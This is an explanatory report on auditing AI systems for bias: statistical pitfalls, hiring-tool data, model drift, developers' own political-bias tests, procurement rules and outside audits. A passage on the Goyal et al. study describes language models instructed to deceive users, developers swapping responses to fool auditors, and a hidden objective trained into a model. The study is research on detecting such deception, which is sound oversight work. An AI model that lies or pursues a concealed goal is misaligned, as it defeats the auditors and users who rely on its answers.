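The models were about equally polite to speakers with different accents. When the judge compared the respectfulness of replies to two accents, it rated them equal 88% of the time. The differences were in how helpful the advice was. LFM2-Audio's average helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for Southern British accents, which scored highest, than for Eastern European accents, which scored lowest. In Qwen3-Omni, the gap between accents was only 0.14 points. An audit that measured only rudeness, or averaged the models together, would have missed most of these differences.

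The choice of judge also affected the result. The language model rated the reply to the Eastern European accent worst in 52 of 238 groups of replies, and the reply to the Chinese accent worst in 45. Random choice among the six accents would have put each one last about 40 times, so the differences are small, and they were not statistically significant. Human raters were more sensitive to the bias than the language model. Automated judging makes large audits affordable, but auditors should have people check a sample, because a judge that fails to detect a difference will make the audited model look fair.

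### How certain is the result?

An audit should report a range as well as a gap. For two separate groups, an approximate 95% interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ ]

If the selection rates are 30% and 20%, with 100 people in each group, the gap is 10 points, plus or minus 12. The data are compatible with anything from a 22-point gap to a 2-point advantage for the second group. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval narrows to between 6 and 14 points. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases.

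An audit can make many requests and still have a small sample. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying the founder's name and university. Each run made 5,400 requests but used only 36 names, six from each of six origins. If a model favors one French name for reasons unrelated to its origin, asking about that name many times makes the quirk look like a precise measurement of how the model treats French people. Auditors can avoid this by using more names and by treating each name, rather than each request, as the unit when they calculate uncertainty.

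One of Facchini's results depended on whether the analysis treated requests or names as the independent units. When Facchini repeated the test a year later, GPT-4.1 no longer invested more in founders with French names than in those with White American names. The p-value for this change was below 0.001 with requests as the units, meaning that chance would rarely produce such a large change, and 0.015 with names as the units.

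Even that second figure is too optimistic, because Facchini tested nine differences. The more comparisons an auditor makes, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. Facchini used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, here nine. The p-value for French names rose to 0.13, which is no longer significant.

Such corrections reduce false alarms but can hide real bias. Bommasani and colleagues, who tested hundreds of jobs, used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is meant to keep false alarms to 5% of the findings on average. They add that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in law, since a regulator can investigate a single suspicious job.

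An audit that finds no significant bias doesn't show that a model is fair, because the audit may have been too small to detect bias. Auditors can check this by planting a known bias and seeing whether their method detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this, their method recovered disparities in line with the sizes they had planted, which makes their finding of no significant bias more informative than the same finding from an untested method.

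### How averages hide gaps

The clearest example of an audit passing a biased system comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants through online games. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees and then recommends applicants who resemble them. The records covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022.

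Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, and every group passed the four-fifths rule. In earlier research, pymetrics had reached the same conclusion.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, because discrimination is assessed job by job under US guidelines. They left out positions where too few applicants had reported their race.

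| Group | Positions tested | Ratio below 0.8 and significant | Still significant after correction | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |

The last column includes only positions whose results stayed significant after correction. If Black and Asian applicants for those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. This gap arose even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds and the games contain no explicit questions about race.

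Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained how averages hide bias in an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). A model might select too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends half of the White applicants for each, but 70% of the Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs. Overall, it recommends 50% of each group, so the Black selection rate divided by the White rate is 1, a perfect score. For finance jobs alone, the ratio is 0.6.

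The actual pattern was less symmetrical than Bana's example. Black applicants were disadvantaged in some jobs, but White applicants were not comparably disadvantaged in others, facing a significant disadvantage in only 0.5% of positions after correction. Grouping the positions by occupation still hid most of the disparities. Among the named occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8 (0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants), and each ratio is based on ten or fewer positions.

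Smaller categories are harder to examine because each one contains fewer people. Bommasani and colleagues could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for effects on Black applicants, and about 60% of all applicants had not reported their race. They expect they undercounted the affected applicants. An auditor who wanted to examine, say, Black women over 50 in each job would have even less data.

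Their results show that selection rates were unequal, but not that the difference was unjustified. They did not test whether the games predict performance at work. If the games do, a gap in selection rates could partly reflect a relevant difference between the applicants. Otherwise, using the tool would be hard to defend for any applicant.

An employer that audits only its own decisions can't discover another kind of harm, in which the same people are rejected elsewhere for the same reasons. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The positions differed in how selective they were, but a more careful calculation by Bommasani and colleagues also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

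### How results expire

An audit describes a system on the day of the test. A company that uses a language model over the internet cannot control when the provider changes it. Facchini measured how much this matters by repeating the investment test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in all.

Only one of the four models in the first round, GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts. The table shows some of the gaps in investment, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts to make them comparable. A positive number means the first group received more.

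| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and ordinary universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women and men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese and US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British and US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Facchini tested all nine comparisons together and found that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005). No single change was significant after correction when Facchini treated the name as the unit of analysis, so it is uncertain which biases changed. Facchini detected no change over the five weeks between the last two rounds. These results are reasonably good evidence that something changed during the year, though only for one model. Facchini can't tell whether the provider altered how it ran the model or replaced it, and the 2025 records don't include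 the provider's confirmation of which model answered.

The preference for founders from elite universities appeared in every run of every model. Facchini chose this preference because it was large enough to track, and doesn't claim that it is unfair. Its form could change a great deal when a provider released a new model. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities at a rate 7 percentage points higher than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,400 more on average. Its 2026 successor widened the gap in funding rates to 33 points but gave the elite-university founders it funded only about €9,400 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts would conclude that the bias had shrunk.

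A model's behavior can change within weeks. The gap between elite and ordinary founders for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 grew from 0.71 in September 2026 to 0.88 five weeks later. In October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice of changes, whereas an audit under New York City's hiring law can count as evidence for up to a year. Facchini thinks it would be better to repeat the audit whenever the model changes and to require every response to include the exact version that produced it.

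### Fair scores for the wrong goal

A tool can treat groups equally while doing something useless or harmful. A program that recommended applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 and would pass any paired test. The health-care algorithm that used cost to represent need would have passed an audit of its cost predictions. Before comparing groups, an auditor therefore has to ask whether the tool measures what its users think it measures, and whether they should use it for that purpose.

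An audit of the model alone also leaves out the people who act on its advice. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that 528 people who chose job candidates with help from simulated language models mirrored the models' biases. Employers often rely on a person to catch a tool's mistakes, and an auditor can test whether this works by comparing final decisions made with and without the tool.

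### What different kinds of access allow

What an auditor can establish depends on what the developer or user discloses. With the least disclosure, called black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's data, weights or training.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Gaps in the cases tested | Causes of the gaps; whether users get the same model |
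| Records of real decisions | Impact ratios for actual applicants | Whether the model reacted to the group or to something related to it |
| Probabilities | Preferences too weak to change an answer, including scores on tests such as CrowS-Pairs | Whether those preferences affect decisions |
| Weights and activations | How the model represents groups; whether steering reduces a gap | Which training data caused the bias |
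| Training data and records | What the developer removed, added or rewrote | Whether those changes reduced bias |
| Models trained with and without the curated data | The effect of curation on the bias tested | The effect on other models and uses |

Having the weights also partly solves the problem of expiry, because an auditor can keep a copy and test it again years later. By then, however, the provider may be offering a different model.

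### Trading access for queries

Companies often refuse deeper access to protect trade secrets or privacy, so it matters whether auditors could make do with other resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's access, data and compute. Access ranged from the model's answers to the activations in its inner layers. Data meant the number of queries, and compute meant the size of the probe.

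Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on three tasks. The first was to estimate a model's demographic parity gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. To know the right answers, they trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave them gaps of different sizes.

The second task was to catch a cheating developer. When the auditor asks about one case, the developer instead returns the model's response to a similar case that had the opposite result. A lender might do this to hide its rejections of women. The third task was to detect lies by four large language models that had sometimes been instructed to deceive the user.

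In the table, error is the average distance from the true gap. AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
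| Catching swapped responses | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, given enough access | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | The first inner layer adds 0.13 to AUROC, and further layers add little | Adds 0.17 without inner layers and 0.06 with them | Adds little |

For measuring bias, asking the model more questions helped more than looking inside it. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and more outputs make an average more precise. The benefit of a larger probe probably matters less in practice, since an auditor of a real hiring tool can count how many men and women it selects and calculate the difference without a neural network.

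Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers could do no better than guess whether a response belonged to the case the auditor had asked about, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw score and inner layers helped, because these contain traces of the original input. A black-box audit therefore depends on trusting whoever supplies the answers. An auditor can reduce that dependence by testing the public product through ordinary accounts, where the developer can't easily tell an audit from normal use.

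In the lie-detection task, more queries usually couldn't make up for a lack of access to the model's inner layers. Probes trained on 3,000 conversations without any inner layers scored 0.90 on average, while those trained on 100 conversations using one inner layer scored 0.92. But the probes had mostly learned to recognise one kind of lie. Those with the most data and access scored 0.99 on average on that kind, but only 0.67 on kinds they hadn't been trained on.

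The fairness results come from tiny classifiers with five inputs each, so they don't show how many queries an auditor would need for a chatbot. Goyal and colleagues also didn't vary access to training data, though they suggest that others could extend their method to do so. The closest evidence they cite is an exercise in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only send queries failed. The exercise didn't concern social bias, and it doesn't show how much the data helped apart from the weights.

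### Checking a claim about curated data

Suppose a developer says that balancing its training data made its new model less biased. An auditor with black-box access can check whether the new model shows a smaller gap than the old one. But the gap could have shrunk because of post-training, a hidden instruction to avoid stereotypes, or a change in the model's design. Outsiders can sometimes extract passages of training text by querying a model, but a few passages aren't enough to tell how often the whole corpus describes nurses as women.

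An auditor with access to a model's weights could find that the model links nursing with women only weakly, but the weights contain no list of the documents used to train it.

To verify the curation, the auditor needs the data from before and after the change and the code used to change it. They can count the mentions of each group, measure associations such as the one between nurses and women, and read a random sample of the deleted or rewritten sentences, which would also show whether the filter had removed harmless text about minorities. The auditor must also confirm that the developer trained the released model on the curated version. Training logs can help if they include a digital fingerprint of each data file, a short string of characters that changes whenever the file does.

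Even complete records wouldn't show that the curation reduced the bias. To show that, the auditor needs a comparison model that differs only in its data. Without one, the auditor may attribute a side effect of further training to the curation, as Görge and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment showed. One pair of models may not be enough, because scores also vary with the random seed. Repeating the pretraining of a leading model for an audit would be extremely expensive. More realistically, the developer could train several small models on each version of the data and let the auditor test them, though small models may not respond to curation as large ones do.

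Auditing how training data was curated requires developers to have kept records of it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documenting their data as slow and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once, and that information about data from outside suppliers can be especially poor. If a developer has discarded the original data and kept no log of what its filters removed, even an auditor with full access to the company's systems can't reconstruct what the curation did.

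## Can developers be relied on to audit their own models?

A developer can examine its own models more thoroughly than anyone else because it already has the data, training records and computing power that an outside auditor would have to request. But when a developer assesses its own model in an internal audit, outsiders usually can't tell how well it did so or what it left out of the published results.

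### The case for internal audits

Normally only the developer can train models with and without curated data and compare them. Its staff can also read what a filter deleted and measure bias in real conversations. OpenAI, for example, applied its test for political bias to a sample of ChatGPT's answers to users. An outside auditor could do this only if OpenAI handed over its users' private conversations.

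Developers can also test a model before anyone uses it. Verma and colleagues point out that when an external audit begins after release, harmful effects can spread while the remedy is delayed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a six-month external audit would often describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

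Secrecy is another reason to keep audits inside the company. Some employees already have access to a model's weights or training data, and each outsider given access is another person who could leak them.

Finally, the developer can fix what it finds. Anthropic rewards its Claude models during training for answering in ways that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. It can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Outside researchers discovered the racial bias in the health-care algorithm described earlier, but only its manufacturer could change the product.

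### Keeping the auditors separate from the builders

Banks and listed companies usually have an internal audit function, a permanent unit that checks the other departments. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board of directors, so a manager whose department does badly can't bury the result. Gomez and colleagues worked out how AI developers could set up such a unit. They had catastrophic risks in mind, such as help with biological weapons, but the same procedure could cover bias:

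1. The chief audit executive identifies the main risks and lists the teams, systems and decisions that affect them.
2. The executive proposes a plan of audits, and the board approves it.
3. The auditors collect evidence from documents, interviews, test results, logs and code.
4. They report to the board, and the managers responsible fix the problems.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish between auditing the model, the systems around it and how the company makes decisions. For bias, an audit of the model might check whether the developer's tests measure what its staff think they measure. An audit of the surrounding systems might check whether anyone acted on users' complaints about biased answers. An audit of decision-making might establish who can delay a release because of a bad result. Results about a model go out of date fastest, while the rules for approving a release change less often.

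A developer's audit unit can consist of employees, an outside firm, or a chief audit executive on staff who brings in specialists. Employees protect secrets better but may look less independent. The mixed arrangement lets the company show its most sensitive material only to the auditors who need it, in a secure room if necessary.

Reporting to the board doesn't make the auditors fully independent, because they still work for the company. Gomez and colleagues mention an earlier concern that real independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Auditors who own shares in the company would also lose money if a damaging finding delayed a release.

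So far this is mostly a proposal. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks AI developers' company-wide controls in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the political-bias tests below on their own models, so the tests are internal audits in a broad sense, but neither company describes a review by a separate unit that answers to the board.

### Two developers' tests for political bias

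In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which made political neutrality a condition of selling language models to US agencies. OpenAI published a test for political bias that October, and Anthropic published one in November. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign. The order gave both companies a commercial reason to look neutral, though Anthropic had already been reporting on political bias in its new models since February.

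In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the test consists of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from an angry liberal version through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. On immigration, one angry question describes border policy as racist and another describes the country as being invaded. GPT-5 then grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

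- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other without being asked to
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The worst bias scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, but angry questions produced more, and angry liberal questions had a larger effect than angry conservative ones.

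OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. That figure is so low partly because most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If 1% of its answers concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. A rate of 0.01% is also 100,000 answers in every billion. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero for bias, so the estimate presumably depends on a cut-off between biased and unbiased answers, which OpenAI doesn't give.

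Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. One request in a pair might ask for an argument in favour of the Democrats' health-care policy, and the other for an argument in favour of the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, mainly on whether the two in a pair were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

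| Model | Developer | Tested with a system prompt? | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Yes | 66% |

Anthropic didn't put its own models first, which counts in its favour. But the comparison between Claude and GPT-5 isn't a fair one. Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The five-point gap might shrink or vanish if both models had the same instructions. (Gemini had none either and still scored highest, so a model can do well without them.)

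The choice of grader is another problem, since Claude might grade a model that shares its slant as neutral. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs pass. If each grader passed 90% of pairs at random, roughly the average score in the table, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). On that assumption, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.56, or moderate agreement. The two graders might also share a slant because they learned from similar text.

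The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether evading a request counts as bias.

Neither test settles what political neutrality is. Anthropic's score doesn't show which side got the worse answers in the pairs that failed. It also rewards a model for supporting both sides equally well, although on some questions the evidence is much stronger for one side. OpenAI's test grades each answer separately, so it could miss a model that answers conservatives adequately and liberals slightly better. Anthropic states that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that other measures could give quite different results.

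Anthropic's test is much easier to check than OpenAI's. Anthropic released all the prompts and the grader's instructions, so anyone can rerun the comparison with different system prompts or a different grader. OpenAI published examples and a simplified version of its grader's instructions.

### Newer results

Anthropic now includes the test in its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of two earlier models. The company had changed how the grader handled unusual formats, which slightly altered the older models' scores, and it left out Claude Fable 5 because it hadn't rerun the test on that model. Anthropic ran all the tests with the even-handedness system prompt, so the results didn't show how the model behaves when a company writes its own instructions.

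The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, filled this gap, though Claude was still the grader. Anthropic reported that, without a system prompt, even-handedness rose from 94.9% in Mythos 5 to 98.3% in Mythos 5.1, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. With the system prompt, the public version of the model did about as well as other recent Claude models.

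Both cards also report results on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. When the text made the right answer clear, Claude Sonnet 5 was correct 72.4% of the time, compared with 88.1% for its predecessor, because it too often answered that the question couldn't be determined. Anthropic published and explained the drop, so developers do sometimes disclose bad results from their own audits.

### Comparing the results with outside measurements

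Outside researchers have found more political slant than these figures might suggest. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) collected judgements from 10,007 Americans on answers by 24 models to 30 political questions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant. A short instruction to be neutral reduced it, which fits Anthropic's remark about system prompts.

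The developers' figures may still be right, because the study came out before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured how answers look to readers, who may see slant in an accurate statement they dislike. But the study does measure the direction of the slant, which Anthropic's score leaves out. OpenAI's finding that angry liberal questions affect its models most is compatible with a lean to the left.

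For social bias, the contrast between internal and outside results is sharper. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, Mythos 5.1 was 100% accurate and had a bias score of 0.03%. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model with different safeguards, and in Facchini's investment test its preference for founders from elite universities grew within weeks. BBQ couldn't have detected this because it doesn't ask the model to make investments, and a report written at launch couldn't have included the later change. Karvonen and Marks's hiring test also found a racial gap in an older model, Claude 4 Sonnet. A near-perfect score on an easy test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will make investment or hiring decisions.

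### What the US government asks of vendors

The executive order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies. The office issued them in December 2025 as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo covers any language model an agency buys, except for national security systems, and sets two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

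Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. If an agency thinks its planned use requires it, the agency may also request, among other things, the vendor's own bias tests and its methods for running them. So a vendor can meet the minimum without running a separate test for political bias, although a system card often includes some test results.

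Under the memo, the agency that buys a model decides whether the model complies. The memo sets no pass mark, requires no outside audit, and advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. An agency can cancel the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Deliberate bias would be especially hard to prove from the required documents, since even a good test of a model's answers can't show what its developer intended.

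The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memo into a stricter contract clause. A contractor must test for ideological and demographic bias, check every year that the system still complies, and fix at no extra cost any bias the government finds. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment. The contractor still runs the tests, and it provides a summary only when the department asks for one. The clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves it unclear who writes them. The clause doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations manage and operate the department's facilities.

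The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys products and services for much of the government, has proposed a contract clause under which it would check models itself. It published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and revised it in June. The law firm Jenner & Block explains in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that the government could test a model at any time, without warning, using questions it hadn't shown the contractor. The government would have to reveal the questions only if it penalised the contractor for bias. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

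Keeping the government's test questions secret would stop developers from training their models to pass, but it would also stop outsiders from checking whether the government's idea of neutrality was slanted, at least until a dispute arose.

### What a developer can choose

The main objection to internal audits is that the developer chooses the test, the standard for passing it and which results to publish, so it can mislead people even if every number it reports is accurate.

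The choice of test matters most. Pymetrics concluded from overall figures that its hiring software passed the four-fifths rule, but Bommasani and colleagues found gaps by examining each job. The health-care manufacturer also had the data it needed to find the racial bias in its algorithm, but outside researchers reported it first. Both developers had plenty of access but lacked a different way of looking at the data. Outsiders are more likely to bring one because they did not design the product.

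A developer can also train a model on material that resembles its own test. OpenAI says it built its evaluation both to test its models and to train them. That is a sensible way to reduce bias, but a better score could then mean the model has learned to handle the evaluation's 100 topics rather than politics in general. Someone would need to test it on new topics to find out.

The standard for passing is just as flexible. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic committed in these publications to delaying a model that scored below a set threshold, so it's hard to say what would count as failing.

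Developers that choose which test results to publish can present a chance result as progress. Suppose a new model is exactly as biased as the old one, and its developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one test shows an improvement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer published only that test, it would appear to have reduced bias. Announcing the tests in advance and publishing all the results would prevent this.

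*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review from Simula, a research centre in Norway, found milder problems of this kind. It compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's best results, because these depended on private test methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The card did disclose that the new model was worse in some respects, such as resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, but beneath a reassuring headline. The reviewers found similar limitations at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than those companies in some areas. The review focused on safety and general abilities, so it is only indirect evidence about how developers report bias.

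Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* argues that companies can't be trusted to certify themselves when customers can't judge the product. It compares AI to tinned meat before 1906 and to Boeing's 737 MAX. The US regulator had left part of the MAX's safety certification to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people. The paper adds that if agencies rely on vendors' tests, companies will still be certifying themselves under M-26-04. Forum AI evaluates political bias and recommends private certifiers, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

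Its examples are all cases in which self-regulation failed, so they can't show how often it fails. Its comparison with medicines also supports a less drastic conclusion. Drug companies generally run or pay for the trials of their own products, but a regulator sets the requirements and reviews the results before a drug goes on sale. Similarly, AI developers could do much of the testing while somebody else chose the questions and checked a sample of the answers. At present, the test results that customers read in system cards don't get these outside checks.

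### Commissioned audits in New York City

A commissioned audit, in which an organisation pays an outside firm to assess it, can produce unwelcome findings. An audit that Meta commissioned in 2020 found failures to protect civil rights on its platform, including in its handling of voter suppression and hate speech. Meta chose to commission that audit, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 made such audits compulsory.

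Since July 2023, New York City law has required employers in the city to get an independent bias audit of any automated tool that substantially assists their hiring or promotion decisions. The auditor calculates impact ratios by race and sex, and the employer publishes them and tells applicants that it uses the tool. The employer picks and pays the auditor. City rules bar auditors who helped build or use the tool or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest.

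Very few employers have published an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. In a related project, two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and Data & Society in the United States, interviewed auditors and other experts. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), which reports on that project, identified only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit.

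One reason is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under the final rules, a tool is covered only if it is the main factor in a decision or overrides the other factors. An employer can say its recruiters give the tool's score less weight than their own judgement, and outsiders can't easily check. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer doesn't use such a tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. An interviewee told the researchers that heavy lobbying by large employment companies had narrowed the law's scope. Earlier drafts would also have made the tools' vendors, rather than employers, responsible for the audits.

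The law also lets an employer keep using a tool that gets a terrible result. It relies on publicity to improve hiring, but an employer that expects a bad result has a good reason not to publish one. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed and had no clear professional standards to follow. Groves concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a strong system of outside auditing. The law did give auditors a standard test, and some companies reportedly adopted wider safeguards because of it.

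Official enforcement has also been weak. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the city department responsible received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Applicants often can't tell that a tool rejected them, which makes it hard for them to complain.

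The New York evidence shows how a law requiring commissioned audits can fail when employers can easily avoid it. Nobody repeated the audits, so it's unclear from this evidence whether the auditors' reports were accurate.

### An experiment with paid auditors

The best evidence on that question comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. About half of the plants, chosen at random, continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the experiment changed several things:

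- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant couldn't reward a favourable report.
- Technical staff went back to some plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Auditors who worked under both arrangements also reported more truthfully under the new one, so incentives mattered as well as the honesty of individual auditors.

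The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. More honest reports evidently gave plants a reason to clean up, since the regulator could fine or close them.

This is strong evidence that auditors may report what their client wants when the client chooses and pays them. AI auditors depend on their clients in the same way, and an employer that wants a clean report can look for a lenient auditor. But the experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It also compared two ways of using outside auditors and didn't test internal audits.

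Auditing hiring tools is fairly similar to auditing the Gujarat plants. Many employers use the tools, the impact ratio is a standard measure, and a second auditor with the same records could recalculate it. But unlike the Gujarat arrangement, New York's law lacks a regulator that acts on bad results. Without one, honest auditing might make the reports more accurate but hiring no fairer.

General chatbots are a harder case. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and instruments to measure it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't use the same definition of political bias. If a second auditor repeated a test and got the same score, that wouldn't show that the test was a good one. Random assignment also works best with many auditors and many clients, but only a few companies build the leading models, and few auditors have the skills and security arrangements to examine them. Someone would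 also have to fund the central pool, since developers would neither choose nor pay the auditors.

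## Would independent, publicly funded auditors do better, and how could they be set up?

An independent audit is done by someone the audited organisation neither chooses nor pays. Independent academics found the racial bias in the health-care algorithm described earlier. Public money can pay for more independent audits, but it also gives politicians some control over which biases auditors look for.

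### What outsiders have achieved

The best-known independent audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research. It tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing test collections showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

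Microsoft's program was right 93.7% of the time overall. But when Buolamwini and Gebru divided the results by gender and skin type, they found it was wrong about 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. The other two programs were wrong about more than a third of the darker-skinned women.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same three companies and added two that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows error rates for darker-skinned women:

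| Company | Named in 2018? | First test, 2017 | Second test, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
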